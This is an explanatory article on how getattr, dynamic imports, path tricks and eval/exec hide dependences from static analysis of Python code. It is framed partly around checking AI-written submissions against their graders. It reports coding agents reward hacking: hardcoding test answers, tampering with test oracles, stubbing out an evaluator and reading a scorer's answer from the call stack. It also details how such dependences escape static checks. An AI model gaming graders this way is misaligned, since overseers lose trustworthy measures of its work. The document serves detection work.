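# How reflection, eval and dynamic imports hide dependences from static analysis of Python code

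## What a static dependence analysis looks for in a Python program

Static dependence analysis computes which functions, modules and files a program can use or affect from the program's text, without running it. Programmers have long relied on it for maintenance. An editor needs it to rename a function everywhere at once, and a security scanner needs it to check whether a project calls a library function with a known flaw. A newer use is checking code written by AI systems. Other programs grade this code automatically, and the people who run the grading want to know whether a submission can use or affect the tests, the expected answers or the scoring code.

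Dependences in Python code are hard to find statically because a running program can choose which module to import or which file to open, compile new code from a string, and replace functions that belong to other modules. These connections may not appear in the program's text. Rak-amnouykit, Milanova and colleagues, whose *PoTo* analysis works out which objects each variable can refer to, call static analysis of Python challenging because of the language's dynamic features and many external libraries.

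### A repository with four files

A small repository will serve as the example throughout.

```
solution.py            the submitted code, with a function total(order)
tests/test_total.py    the test file
tests/conftest.py      configuration for pytest, a common test framework
tests/expected.json    sample orders and their expected totals
```

Every file under `tests/` counts as a grader file, meaning one that helps decide whether submitted code passes. The layout is realistic. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark that measures how often coding agents cheat on programming problems, gave each agent a directory with a `solution.py` to fill in, a `test.py` that ran it and a `test_cases.json` with inputs and answers. The agent could view, edit and run all of them.

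The test file in the example does nothing unusual:

```python
import json
from solution import total

def test_total():
    with open("tests/expected.json") as f:
        cases = json.load(f)
    for case in cases:
        assert total(case["order"]) == case["answer"]
```

A static tool starts by parsing this text into a syntax tree, in which every statement and expression becomes a node of a known type. Python ships with a module for the purpose, and its documentation, Python's *ast*, lists the node types. The second import and the call to `open()` come out, slightly abridged, as

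```
ImportFrom(module='solution', names=[alias(name='total')], level=0)
Call(func=Name(id='open'), args=[Constant(value='tests/expected.json')])
```

This is the easy case because each node contains the name of a dependency as a plain string. The tool reads off two dependence edges, one from the test file to `solution.py` and one from the test file to `expected.json`. If `solution.py` contained the same `open()` line, the tool would just as easily find an edge from `solution.py` to `expected.json`, which a grader would want to know about.

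Working tools do this for files as well as modules. Pants' *python-infer*, a settings page for version 2.12 of the build tool, describes an option that infers file dependencies from any string that looks like a file path, such as the argument of `open()`. By default the string must contain at least one slash, so `"tests/expected.json"` would count but `"expected.json"` would not. The method is rough, and the page also explains how to suppress false matches. It fails when the full path doesn't appear in the code. In *Is there some way I can get pants with...*, a thread on the tool's community forum, a user asked whether Pants could detect data files that a program opens by looping over a folder listing, and was told that this would require writing a plugin.

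### The import graph, the call graph and data flow

An import graph has files or modules as its nodes and an edge wherever one imports another. To build it, a tool collects the import statements from every syntax tree and matches each module name to a file by imitating the interpreter's search. According to Python's *The import system*, the interpreter first checks a cache of loaded modules, then consults a series of finders, one of which searches a list of directories and zip files. Importing a dotted name such as `parent.one` also executes the `__init__.py` of `parent`, so a single statement can produce several edges. Ruff's *Add a subcommand to generate dependency graphs* gave the code checker a command for building this graph, which it outputs as a map from each file to other files in the project.

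The import graph for the example repository shows that the test file imports `solution.py` and the standard `json` module. It shows nothing for `conftest.py`. No file imports it, because pytest finds it by name and loads it automatically.

A call graph is more fine-grained, with functions as nodes and possible calls as edges. The edge from `test_total` to `total` is easy to find because the import shows where the name `total` comes from. But a Python program can also store functions in variables and pass them to other functions. *PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021), which presents a call-graph tool for Python, illustrates the difficulty with a small encryption class. The class's `apply` method takes a message and a function, and calls that function. One line of the program passes `encrypt` and another passes `decrypt`, but neither name appears in the body of `apply`.

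PyCG deals with this in two stages. It first records which objects each name may stand for, based on every assignment, argument and return value, and repeats this until a further pass adds nothing. Then, for each call, it links the calling function to every function that the called name may stand for. Here that gives edges from `apply` to both `encrypt` and `decrypt`. Pyan, an older tool that does not follow values from one function into another, misses both. PyCG also ignores conditions and counts both branches of an `if`, so an edge in the graph means that a call may happen in some run. This is a mild form of over-approximation, the policy of reporting every possibility that the analysis cannot rule out.

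Data-flow analysis extends the same tracking from functions to values of every kind, following each value from where it enters the program to where it ends up. In the test file, the contents of `expected.json` go into `cases`. The orders then go into `total()`, while the answers go only into the comparison. Taint tracking is data-flow analysis that starts from a marked source. For a grader, the natural source to mark would be the answer file, to check whether anything from it reaches the value that `total()` returns.

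This takes some care even in so short a file. The tool has to model `json.load()` as returning the contents of the file. PyCG, by contrast, analyses only modules inside the package being analysed and ignores the return value of a function whose code it does not have. A tool that did not distinguish the `"order"` entries in `cases` from the `"answer"` entries would also wrongly report that the expected answers flow into `total()`.

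### Sound, recall and precision

An analysis is sound if it reports every dependence that can occur in any run. Most practical tools miss some dependences. Recall is the percentage of real edges that a tool reports, and precision is the percentage of reported edges that are real.

Suppose ten edges can occur when a program runs, and a tool reports eight edges, six of them real. Its recall is 6/10, or 60 percent, and its precision is 6/8, or 75 percent. The tool is unsound on this program because it misses four real edges, though missing even one would make it unsound.

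Soundness alone is easy to achieve. *NoCFG* (2021), a paper on another Python call-graph tool, notes that a graph connecting every function to every other is sound by construction. If the program above has 20 functions, such a graph has 400 edges, counting functions that call themselves. Recall is then 100 percent, but precision is only 2.5 percent, so the graph doesn't help whoever has to check it. Useful tools balance recall and precision.

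Claims of soundness also call for some caution, because a soundness proof covers only the language features that the method models. *NoCFG* formally proves that its method is sound, yet the tool missed about a tenth of the calls recorded in five real projects. The paper attributes this to the tool's lack of support for reflection, in which a program examines or changes its own objects, modules and functions by name while it runs.

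The word "complete" is also ambiguous. Salis and colleagues call a call graph complete when it has no false edges, while *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) uses the word for a graph that has every real edge.

### Three connections that matter for grading

A test has to run the submitted code to check it, and usually both run in the same Python interpreter, or at least in the same container (an isolated file system with its own processes). *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the main frameworks for testing coding agents and found that in most of them the grader trusts results from an environment that the agent's code controls. Pytest is exposed in two ways, because it executes submitted code and also loads submitted files, including `conftest.py` (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in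 Multi-Agent Coding Systems*).

Gabor and colleagues tested three commercial coding agents with models from 2025. On 145 well-specified problems, they found hardcoded answers to the visible tests in one submission from OpenAI's Codex and three from Anthropic's Claude Code. On only nine other problems, whose tests rejected some correct solutions, they found four such submissions from Codex and three from Claude Code. These counts are small, but nobody had told the agents to cheat.

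What a static analysis should look for depends on the kind of connection between the submission and its grader.

In the simplest case, the program reads grader files. For example, `total()` might open `tests/expected.json`, look up the order and return the stored answer. *EvilGenie* counts this as reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task. It also counts cases where the agent reads the answers while it works and types them into `solution.py` as special cases. The submitted program then never reads the answer file, so it has no edge to that file for a dependence analysis to report, however good the analysis is.

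Reading a grader file is not always a hack. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) explicitly excludes from its count cases where an agent reads `test.py` or `test_cases.json` without editing them. A dependence edge to a grader file shows what the code can do. Whether that is cheating depends on the rules of the task and on where the data goes next, which has to be traced with data-flow analysis in addition to the edge.

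A program can also change how the grader behaves, for example by writing to a grader file. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, "test-oracle tampering" includes changes to fixtures (the prepared data and objects that tests use), snapshots of earlier output and markers that skip a test. If the agent makes such a change before it submits, comparing the files before and after will show it, which is how *EvilGenie* detects edits. But a comparison made before the submitted program runs can't show changes that the program makes while running.

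The program can also replace a function in memory without changing any file. Programmers call this monkeypatching, and test suites often do it, for instance to swap a network client for a dummy that returns canned replies. A submission can do the same to the code that judges it. Houlamy and colleagues cite a case from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model replaced the evaluator with a stub that accepted everything. In such cases the analysis looks for an edge from `solution.py` to a function that the grader will call later, which may be in a module they both use rather than in the grader's own code.

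The easiest connection to overlook is a function's access to its caller. For each active function call, the interpreter keeps a frame, a record that holds the call's local variables and a link to the caller's frame. Logging libraries use frames to print the file and line a message came from. `total()` could use them to identify `test_total` as its caller and read that function's local variables, including `cases`. The call graph would still look normal, with the same single edge from test to solution that every tested program has. The information travels back along that edge, and `solution.py` need not contain the name of any grader file. METR has also seen a model search the call stack for an answer the scorer had already computed.

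### What a missing edge costs

For many purposes a missing edge is a nuisance. If an editor misses one call when renaming a function, one name stays unchanged, and the programmer soon finds out. A missing edge becomes serious when somebody takes it to mean that some code or file cannot be reached.

Salis and colleagues used PyCG to find projects that call library functions with known security flaws. For a flawed function in PyYAML, a library that reads configuration files, the tool found calls in 42 of 106 projects, and anyone can check those results by looking at the lines in question. For a flawed function in Paramiko, a library for secure remote connections, it found no calls in any of 76 projects, 12 of which appeared not to use the library at all. Since there was no line to look at, the researchers had to check by hand that PyCG had not missed anything. They had also downloaded 570 projects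 that depend on PyYAML, but PyCG produced no graph for 464 of them because they were in Python 2. A script that didn't separate these failures from completed analyses would wrongly count them as projects with no dangerous calls.

An analysis that starts at a program's entry points and follows edges never reaches code that only a missing edge leads to, so one missing edge can cause it to miss others. The Android study compared the methods in static call graphs with the methods that ran when the apps were used. Even the tools that link a call to every matching method in the class hierarchy, which should add too many edges rather than too few, found only between 21 and 67 percent of the methods that ran. These figures are for Android apps, but the same mechanism applies to Python programs.

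Published recall figures may overstate how well a tool will work on submissions. PyCG found about 70 percent of the real calls in five ordinary packages, whose developers had no reason to care what a call-graph tool would find. But if an AI system in training earns reward only for submissions that pass a static check, any cheating that survives training will rely on edges the check misses, and recall on the edges used for cheating could be close to zero.

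## Attributes, modules and files named by strings at run time

The test file in the example repository contains the names of its dependences, but a Python program can also build a name while it runs. Three common operations accept such a name: `getattr(obj, name)` fetches an attribute, `importlib.import_module(name)` loads a module, and `open(path)` opens a file.

To report the right edges for one of these calls, a static tool has to work out which strings can reach it and which attribute, module or file each string will refer to. Even for a known string, that can depend on what the program has done so far.

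### Looking up an attribute by name

Programs that accept typed commands often use `getattr()` to pick a method:

```python
class Shop:
    def do_add(self, item): ...
    def do_remove(self, item): ...
    def do_list(self): ...

    def run(self, command, *args):
        method = getattr(self, "do_" + command)
        return method(*args)
```

When the user types `list`, this program calls `do_list()`. Nothing in the source code calls that method by name, so a tool that only matches names would report it as unused.

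When the string is fixed, as in `getattr(x, 'foobar')`, the call is equivalent to `x.foobar`, according to Better Solutions' *getattr function*, which reproduces the official description. The string doesn't have to be a valid Python identifier, so `getattr` can reach attributes that dot notation can't.

In both forms, Python first calls the object's `__getattribute__` method, which normally searches the object, its class and that class's parents. If the search finds a property, Python runs the property's code and returns the result. If it finds nothing, Python calls the class's `__getattr__` method, if there is one, and returns its result. If this fails too, `getattr()` returns the caller's default value, or raises an error if there is none. Even checking whether an attribute exists can run code, because `hasattr()` works by calling `getattr()`. *builtin attr functions* notes that this can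 set off a database query or write to a log.

A `__getattr__` method can also hide the target of a call that looks quite ordinary. Programmers use it to write wrappers:

```python
class Logged:
    def __init__(self, target):
        self.target = target

    def __getattr__(self, name):
        print("using", name)
        return getattr(self.target, name)
```

After `shop = Logged(Shop())`, the call `shop.run("list")` contains the method's name, but `Logged` has no `run` method. To find the method this calls, a tool has to follow the lookup into `__getattr__` and determine which object `self.target` holds. Modules can also have a `__getattr__` function. Some libraries use one to delay loading a submodule until a program first needs it, so reading an attribute can import a file.

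To resolve `getattr(obj, name)`, a tool needs the possible objects as well as the possible strings. In the `Shop` class, `self` will normally be a `Shop` or an instance of a subclass, so the tool can report edges to the three methods whose names begin with `do_` and to any that subclasses add. If the tool could not narrow down the object, it would have to consider every attribute in the program whose name begins with `do_`.

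PyCG, the call-graph tool by Salis and colleagues, ignores the effects of `getattr()` and of `setattr()`, which assigns an attribute by name. It handles functions stored in a dictionary better, because it treats a lookup such as `commands["list"]` like the attribute access `commands.list`.

### Looking up a module by name

`importlib.import_module()` uses the same machinery as an `import` statement but takes the module's name from a string. Suppose a program calls `importlib.import_module("plugins.csv")` and has not yet loaded anything from `plugins`. Python's documentation describes roughly these steps:

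1. Python looks for `plugins.csv` in `sys.modules`, the cache of loaded modules. If there were an entry, Python would return it and stop.
2. Python imports the parent package, which runs `plugins/__init__.py`.
3. Python asks each finder in the list `sys.meta_path` whether it can locate `plugins.csv`. There are three by default: one for built-in modules, one for frozen modules (whose code is part of the interpreter) and one for modules on a search path. The search path is `sys.path` for a top-level module and the parent's `__path__` for a submodule.
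4. The first finder to succeed supplies a loader. Python creates an empty module, enters it in `sys.modules`, and the loader runs the module's code.
5. Python returns whatever `sys.modules` now holds under the name `plugins.csv`. This is usually the new module, but the module's own code may have put a different object there.

The older function `__import__()` also loads `plugins.csv`, but by default it returns the top-level package, `plugins`.

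A running program can change every list and cache used in these steps. If it puts an object into `sys.modules`, later imports of that name return the object without searching for a file. A program can also install an import hook, such as an extra finder, that fetches modules from a database or a web address. The initial `sys.path` comes partly from the environment variable `PYTHONPATH`, and many programs add directories of their own. In an example from PyMOTW's *Modules and Imports*, a program loads a module called `example` from one directory, changes the search path, then reloads the same module name from a different file in another directory.

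Packages can also change where Python looks for their submodules. *When Things Go Wrong*, a help page for PyInstaller, which bundles Python programs, gives the example of `win32com`. The package's `__init__.py` adds a second directory to `__path__`, where Python finds `win32com.shell.shell`. PyInstaller does not run `__init__.py` during its analysis, so it misses the change. If a package has no `__init__.py`, Python may combine several directories of the same name from different places on the search path, so the modules `plugins.csv` and `plugins.json` may be in different directories.

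PyCG uses Python's own `importlib` to carry out this search instead of imitating it. For each imported module, a custom loader records the file's location and stops before running any code. This finds the right file as long as the search path is the same during the analysis as in the real run.

An import can also create a dependence in another file. After loading `plugins.csv`, Python sets an attribute `csv` on the `plugins` package. Any file that has imported `plugins` can then use `plugins.csv` without importing it, but that file then depends on some other part of the program having loaded the submodule.

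### Opening a file by path

`open()` passes the path to the operating system without doing any search of its own. The system starts at the root directory if the path is absolute and at the process's working directory if it is relative, then follows the path one component at a time. It goes up a level at each `..`, and at each symbolic link (a directory entry that points to another path) it continues from the link's target.

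The test file in the example repository opens `tests/expected.json`, which works only if the tests start in the repository's top directory. After `os.chdir("tests")`, a program would have to open the same file as `expected.json`.

Besides a string, `open()` accepts an object with an `__fspath__` method, which Python calls to get the path. It also accepts an integer that refers to a file the process already has open. For an integer, a tool has to look for the path in an earlier call, possibly in another program.

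### Recovering the string from the program text

Some tools miss imports even when the argument is a literal string, the simplest case. PyInstaller's *pyi_hooksample/* documents a trivial package with an import that the tool can't detect, `importlib.import_module('._hidden', __name__)`, where the leading dot means "in this package". A static tool could resolve this call from the line and the file's location, although the documentation attributes the failure to static analysis.

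If the program stores the string in a variable first, the tool needs constant propagation, which records the value assigned to a variable and substitutes that value wherever no other assignment can have changed the variable. *Typify* (2026) presents a tool that infers the types of Python variables. In one of the paper's examples, a line assigns `"os.path"` to a variable and the next line passes the variable to `import_module()`. The type inference tool can't resolve the import and gives the result the type `Any`, which allows any value. The paper explains that the program determines the module name at run time, but the name is a constant and constant propagation would find it.

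*Adaptoring* (2024), a paper on giving libraries alternative interfaces, states that dynamic imports make it impossible for static analysis to determine all call targets in code that uses a library. This is true in general, but it doesn't mean that every such call is hard to resolve.

A variable may also have several possible values:

```python
fmt = "csv"
if wants_json:
    fmt = "json"
module = importlib.import_module("plugins." + fmt)
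```

Here the tool keeps a set of possible values for each string. After the `if`, `fmt` is either `csv` or `json`, so the last line loads `plugins.csv` or `plugins.json`. Sets can grow quickly because joining two strings means combining every possible value of one with every possible value of the other. Three possible directories and four file names give 12 paths, and a loop that keeps adding to a string can produce infinitely many values. At some size the tool has to switch to a coarser description.

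One such description is a known prefix, the longest beginning that all the possible strings share. For `plugins.csv` and `plugins.json` it is `plugins.`, and for an unknown string it is empty. When two strings are joined and the left one is fully known, the result's known prefix is the left string followed by the known prefix of the right one. If only a prefix of the left string is known, the result has that same known prefix. More elaborate analyses use regular expressions, which can also describe a fixed ending such as `.json`.

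Sometimes the program itself narrows an unknown string down:

```python
if name not in ("csv", "json"):
    raise ValueError(name)
```

After these lines, only two values are left. To benefit, a tool has to take conditions into account, which PyCG does not. The tool also needs a rule for each string operation the program uses. Without one for `lower()`, it treats even `"CSV".lower()` as an unknown string.

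Researchers have done more work on this for Java, where a program can also load classes and call methods by name. *JARVIS* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which presents another Python call-graph tool, cites six papers on reflection in Java or Android programs. Two of these supplement static analysis with stack traces and memory snapshots from real runs. *JARVIS* cites no Python research that uses a comparable method.

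### Narrowing 400 modules to 12

Consider a program that exports data in various formats, with one plugin for each:

```python
def load_exporter(name):
    module = importlib.import_module("plugins." + name)
    return module.export
```

Suppose the project has 400 modules, 12 of them plugin files under `plugins/`, and the tool has no information about the value of `name`. Every string that can reach the call begins with `plugins.`, so the tool only has to report the 12 modules with matching names as possible imports for this line. If it ignored the prefix, it would have to report all 400. If a later line calls the function that `load_exporter()` returns, the tool likewise has at most 12 `export` functions to consider.

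Suppose users can select nine of the 12 plugins and the other three are no longer in use. The precision for this line is then 9/12, or 75 percent, if the tool reports 12 edges, and 9/400, or about 2 percent, if it reports 400. Recall is 100 percent in both cases. The tool can also report the edge to `plugins/__init__.py` as certain whenever the line runs, because Python loads the parent package first, even if there is no plugin called `name`.

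For grading, a negative verdict, that some code or file cannot be reached, is more useful. `tests/test_total.py` is not under `plugins/`, so this line can't import it if several assumptions hold. The rest of the program must not have changed `sys.modules`, the import hooks or the package's `__path__` in a way that affects the plugins. The name `plugins` must refer to the project's own directory, not to a package of the same name earlier on the search path. The program must not write a new file into `plugins/` and then load it, and none of the 12 plugins must import the test file. The tool can check the last assumption by following the plugins' imports, but checking the others requires knowledge of the whole program and the machine it runs on.

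Small differences in the code can make the prefix less useful. Without the final dot, `"plugins" + name` could also produce `plugins_old`. In a relative import such as `import_module("." + name, package="shop.plugins")`, a `name` that starts with a dot leads up to the parent package `shop`, because each additional leading dot means one level up.

### Why prefixes are weaker for file paths

In an absolute module name, each further dot leads one level down, so every name that begins with `plugins.` belongs to the `plugins` package. A file path, however, can use `..` to leave the directory it begins with. If a program calls `open("templates/" + name)` and `name` is `../settings.ini`, the path begins with `templates/`, as the analysis predicted, but the file is outside that directory. Similarly, a submission can still read something under `tests/` even if the path is known to begin with `data/`.

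`os.path.join("templates", name)` discards the prefix `templates` if `name` is an absolute path such as `/etc/hosts`. A tool that treats this function as simple concatenation will report a prefix that the real path may not have.

If the whole path is known, the tool can simplify it, for example by reducing `templates/../settings.ini` to `settings.ini`, but this is correct only if `templates` is a real directory. If it is a symbolic link to `/srv/shared/templates`, the operating system follows the link before going up a level, so it opens `/srv/shared/settings.ini`. The tool can look up the links in the repository, but the program may create others while it runs.

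Relative paths also depend on the working directory, which the program can change between two calls to `open()`. Imports can depend on it too, because an empty string in `sys.path` stands for the working directory, and Python checks its current value each time it looks up a module.

Programs that accept file names from untrusted users often resolve the complete path, including all symbolic links, and reject it if it lies outside the permitted directory. A static tool that recognises such a check can use it to limit the candidate files, but it must verify that the check is correct. For instance, a check that the resolved path starts with `/srv/templates` also accepts `/srv/templates_old/notes.txt`, which is in a different directory.

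### When the string comes from outside the program

The name of a plugin often comes from a configuration file, an environment variable or a server. If the configuration file is in the repository and the tool can parse its format, the tool can read the value and replace 12 candidates with one, but this result may be wrong after a user edits the file. An environment variable has its value only on the machine where the program runs, and a server can return a different name each time. The tool can still get the prefix from `"plugins." + name`, but it can't get any part of the module's name from `importlib.import_module(os.environ["EXPORTER"])`.

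A tool then has to drop the edge or add one for every candidate. If it drops the edge, its output is the same as for a program without the import. If it adds an edge for every candidate, each such call in the example project produces 400 edges, not counting installed libraries. When the string names a file, the candidates can include files outside the project, since the program may be able to open any file on the machine.

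The tool can also mark the call as unresolved, much as *Typify*'s tool does with `Any`. This helps only if users of the output distinguish "unresolved" from "no dependence". *Typify* argues that its limitations rarely matter in practice because most Python projects make little use of such constructs. That is a fair defence of a tool for inferring types across many repositories, but it is less reassuring for someone checking a single submission, where one unresolved call could open the answer file.

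Some dependences have no Python call for the tool to mark. Python packages often include extension modules, compiled from languages such as C, that can import other modules directly through the interpreter's C interface. Huang and colleagues likewise report that their tool misses functions called from compiled libraries.

### How PyInstaller and Pants cope

PyInstaller packs a Python program and the modules it needs into an application that people can run without installing Python. If its analysis of the program misses a module, the application fails when it tries to import that module. PyInstaller calls imports that its analysis can't detect "hidden imports". They usually come from `__import__()`, `importlib.import_module()` or extension modules, and sometimes from `exec()` or `eval()`, which run code from a string.

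When PyInstaller finds an import but can't find the module, it writes a warning to a file, but it gives no warning for a hidden import. The help page advises developers to build the application with a debugging option that logs every import, run it, and add the missing modules to a list by hand. This finds only the imports that occur in that run, so a plugin that nobody selected can still be missing.

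Dynamic analysis also requires running the program, which may be unwise if the program comes from a stranger. *Adaptoring*'s prototype uses only static analysis so that users don't accidentally execute code from the internet.

For many packages, the hidden imports are already listed in a file that PyInstaller calls a hook. The hook for part of Python's own `xml.dom` package is a single line naming the module `xml.dom.minidom`. Hooks can also compute their lists. An example hook in PyInstaller's documentation, for the database library SQLAlchemy, starts a separate Python process, imports `sqlalchemy.databases`, reads the package's public names, and puts `sqlalchemy.databases.` in front of each. This is like `"plugins." + name`, except that the hook gets the possible values of `name` by running the package. A hook can also use a helper function that collects every submodule of a package, which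 amounts to adding every candidate under a known prefix.

Developers also have to tell PyInstaller which data files to include. The sample package with the undetected import, for example, has a function that reads a data file.

Kivy, a framework for graphical applications, lets developers either drop edges or add them all. It loads many of its components, which it calls providers, indirectly. Its default PyInstaller hook includes all of them, while an alternative hook leaves them out, so the developer must name the ones the application needs. Kivy's *pyinstaller hooks* describes a compromise, a generator that writes out the full list so that the developer can comment out individual entries.

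Including too much in a PyInstaller build only makes the application larger. A false edge from a submission to a grader file does more harm, because someone has to investigate it or an honest submission may fail. The lists also depend on developers cooperating, which they do because their application won't work if PyInstaller misses a module. The author of a submission has no such reason to declare a hidden import.

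Pants, the build tool that can guess file dependencies from strings, can also treat strings that look like dotted module names as possible imports. Its documentation describes using this option for settings files in Django, a web framework, and for the `pytest_plugins` variable, in which test files list plugins for pytest to load. The option is off by default. When a developer turns it on, Pants considers only strings with at least two dots, so it would ignore `"plugins.csv"`. The option also wouldn't help with `"plugins." + name`, because the literal part doesn't name a plugin.

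Developers can adjust the threshold. With a lower threshold, Pants finds more real imports but also matches more strings that only look like module names. One project on GitHub lowers it to a single dot, and a comment in its configuration file gives a command for checking whether Pants used or ignored a particular string. In April 2026 the Pants developers added a setting for ignoring chosen patterns, according to the commit message on Coveralls (2026), a service that tracks test coverage.

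## Code compiled from strings with eval and exec

Python's built-in functions `eval()` and `exec()` run a string as code, so the string can contain imports, calls, file operations and new function definitions. A string passed to `getattr()` or `open()` only names an attribute or a file. `eval()` takes a single expression and returns its value, while `exec()` takes any sequence of statements and returns `None`. A shop might use `eval()` for discount formulas that its staff write in a settings file, and a library might use `exec()` to generate repetitive methods for a class.

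### From a string to running code

Python can do the work in three separate steps:

```python
tree = ast.parse("price * quantity", mode="eval")
code = compile(tree, "<formula>", "eval")
result = eval(code, {"price": 5, "quantity": 3})
```

The first line turns the text into a syntax tree, here a multiplication of two names. `compile()` turns the tree into a code object, which holds instructions for the interpreter and the constants and names they use. `eval()` executes the code object, and `result` is 15. If a program passes a string to `eval()` or `exec()`, Python does all three steps in one call.

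A program can also skip parsing by building a syntax tree itself and passing it to `compile()` in place of a string, so the code may never exist as text. The second argument, `"<formula>"`, is a file name for error messages, and it can be any label if the code did not come from a file. The third specifies whether the code is one expression (`"eval"`), a sequence of statements (`"exec"`) or a single interactive statement (`"single"`).

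The code object contains the names `price` and `quantity` but not their values. Python looks up the values during execution in two namespaces, globals and locals, which the caller can supply. Executing the string `export(rows)` calls whatever function has the name `export` in those namespaces. A tool that knows the whole string still has to work out what the namespaces contain.

The Python documentation's *Built-in functions* page gives the rules. If the caller supplies neither namespace, the code runs in the caller's own scope. If the caller supplies only globals, Python uses that dictionary for both. If the caller supplies two separate ones, the code runs as if it were in the body of a class, which changes what its functions can find:

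```python
source = """
rate = 2
def double(n):
    return n * rate
"""
```

After `exec(source, names)`, with a single dictionary `names`, `names["double"](4)` returns 8. If `exec` instead receives separate dictionaries for globals and locals, Python stores `rate` in locals but looks it up only in globals when `double` runs. The call then fails or uses a different `rate` already in globals. If `rate` were a function, the same difference could change which function is called.

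The locals passed to `exec()` need not be a dictionary. A message on Python's developer mailing list, *Postponed annotations break inspection of dataclasses*, shows `exec()` working with a custom object whose methods handle each lookup and assignment. Even reading a variable in the string then calls one of these methods.

Inside a function, `exec()` by default gets a fresh copy of the local variables, so assigning to `price` in the executed string doesn't change the function's own `price`. This helps static analysis. However, the code in the string can still assign to variables it declares `global`, and it can change any mutable object it can reach, such as a list.

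Code run with an empty globals dictionary can still call `open()` and the other built-in functions, because Python adds a `__builtins__` entry to any globals dictionary that lacks one. A caller can supply a shorter list of built-ins, but the Python documentation warns that this is not a security mechanism, because the code can still reach all of them. A tool therefore can't conclude from a short list that a string opens no files.

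### What a parser finds

Consider a program that exports some rows:

```python
source = "from plugins.csv import export\nexport(rows)"
exec(source)
```

In the syntax tree, the second line is

```
Call(func=Name(id='exec'), args=[Name(id='source')])
```

This gives one edge, to the built-in `exec()`. The import of `plugins.csv` and the call to `export` are missing because they are inside a string constant, whose contents a parser does not treat as code. If the string had defined a function, that function would be missing too, and any later call to it would have no target in the graph.

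How much a tool can recover depends on where the string came from. In this example the string is a constant, so the tool can propagate it to the call, parse it, analyse the result like any other code and find both edges. It also has to apply the namespace rules and, if the string contains another call to `exec()`, repeat the process.

### Templates with a few holes

Code generators usually fill names into a fixed text:

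```python
for field in ("name", "price"):
    exec(f"def get_{field}(item): return item.{field}")
```

Here the tool can enumerate and parse the two possible strings, which define `get_name` and `get_price`. *The Eval that Men Do*, a study of JavaScript on popular websites by Richards, Hammer and colleagues, describes a similar case on the German news site heute.de. A loop inserted each number from 2 to 10 into the middle of a variable name and passed the result to `eval` to detect the browser's Flash plugin version. An analysis that can determine the loop's range can replace this call with nine ordinary variable reads.

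Enumeration takes a lot of computation when a template has several holes. If every hole is certain to contain a single identifier, the tool can instead parse the template once with placeholders, because the values change only the names in the code.

Without that knowledge, the structure can vary too. The function above reads an attribute if `field` is `price`, but it might also call `refresh()` if `field` is `price or refresh()`. A program can rule this out by checking `field.isidentifier()` first.

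Known prefixes worked well for module names, but they are of little use for code strings, because a prefix such as `discount = ` places almost no limit on what the rest of the code can do.

### Text from outside the program

As with a module name, a tool can read the string passed to `eval` or `exec` if it comes from a file in the repository, but it has nothing to parse if a user types the string or a server sends it.

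If a sound tool cannot determine the string passed to `exec()`, it has to assume much more than it does for an unresolved import, because the string can call any function, open any file and replace functions in other modules. Replacing functions can also make call-graph edges elsewhere wrong. The tool may have resolved a call to `export()` correctly from the program text, but after the `exec()` that name may refer to something else.

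Many researchers have avoided analyzing `eval`. Richards and colleagues list earlier JavaScript studies in which researchers ignored it, assumed that programs hardly used it, or had their tools print a warning and continue as if it had no effect.

### Python's own library generates code

The simplest policy would be to ban `eval()` and `exec()`, but parts of the standard library depend on them. One is `dataclasses`, which writes routine methods for classes that mainly hold data:

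```python
@dataclass
class Item:
    name: str
    price: int = 0
```

A programmer can now create items, print them and compare them, although the class contains no methods. When Python creates the class, `dataclasses` builds the source text of the methods and passes it to `exec()`. The generated comparison method contains the line

```python
return self.name==other.name and self.price==other.price
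```

A tool that doesn't account for this would treat `Item` as inheriting Python's default comparison, which only checks whether two variables refer to the same object. It would also miss the calls to the comparison methods of `name` and `price`.

*Faster (lazier) dataclasses*, a discussion among Python developers, shows the full text generated for a class with two fields and several options switched on. The text defines ten methods, all created by one call to `exec()`. It includes the field names but not the default values, which `dataclasses` passes in as objects under made-up names. The template therefore allows little variation, and a tool can use a hand-written model of the decorator instead of analysing the string. Type checkers such as mypy already have special rules for dataclasses.

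`namedtuple`, which creates tuples with named fields, relies on generated code less than it used to. It once generated a whole class with `exec()` and kept the source in an attribute called `_source`, according to a message quoted by Gaddi (2017), in *Users of namedtuple*. The developers were then considering a change to make Python start faster. `namedtuple` now generates only the function that creates a new tuple. For fields `x` and `y`, it passes this text to `eval()`:

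```python
lambda _cls, x, y: _tuple_new(_cls, (x, y))
```

`namedtuple` rejects field names that are not valid identifiers, so this is a template whose structure a tool can know in advance.

A ban that applies only to the text of a submission would allow `@dataclass` and `namedtuple()`, because using them puts no call to `eval()` or `exec()` in that text. Banning the two functions throughout the process would break both features, as well as ordinary imports, since Python's import system passes each module's code object to `exec()`.

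Test runs depend on generated code even when the tested program doesn't. *Faster (lazier) dataclasses* reports that running pytest on a library that uses no dataclasses itself created 75 of them, each of which would normally involve a call to `exec()`. Listing the installed packages with pip, Python's package installer, created 29.

An exception for library code would have to be updated as the library changes. For example, one proposal would generate each dataclass method only when a program first uses it, because most of these methods go unused. This would make creating an unused dataclass about 85 percent faster, but many of the `exec()` calls would then happen after modules had loaded, so a rule that allowed `exec()` only during loading would stop working.

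Generated functions can also be hard to recognise. Python's `pprint` module, which prints data in a readable layout, relies on undocumented details to check whether `dataclasses` generated a class's `__repr__` method, which produces an object's printed form.

### How websites used eval

The most detailed evidence on everyday use of eval comes from JavaScript. In March 2011, Richards and colleagues used a modified version of WebKit, the software underlying Safari, to record what websites did. They browsed the 100 most popular sites by hand for one to five minutes each. They also loaded the top 10,000 automatically for 30 seconds, once without touching the page and once with random clicks.

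The browser recorded 550,358 calls to `eval`, with 337 megabytes of text. Of the top 100 sites, 82 percent used it, as did about half of the 10,000 sites. The researchers sorted the strings with simple pattern checks, which classified 82 percent of those from the manual sessions and 67 percent of those from the sessions with random clicks. Common types included plain data, reads of a variable or property, assignments and single function calls.

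Many of the calls were unnecessary. In the manual sessions, 76 percent of the strings belonged to types that the researchers considered mostly replaceable by less dynamic features. The replacements have close counterparts in Python:

| Purpose of the `eval` call | JavaScript replacement | Python counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Read data from text | `JSON.parse(str)` | `json.loads(text)` or `ast.literal_eval(text)` |
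| Read a global variable | `window[id]` | `globals()[name]` |
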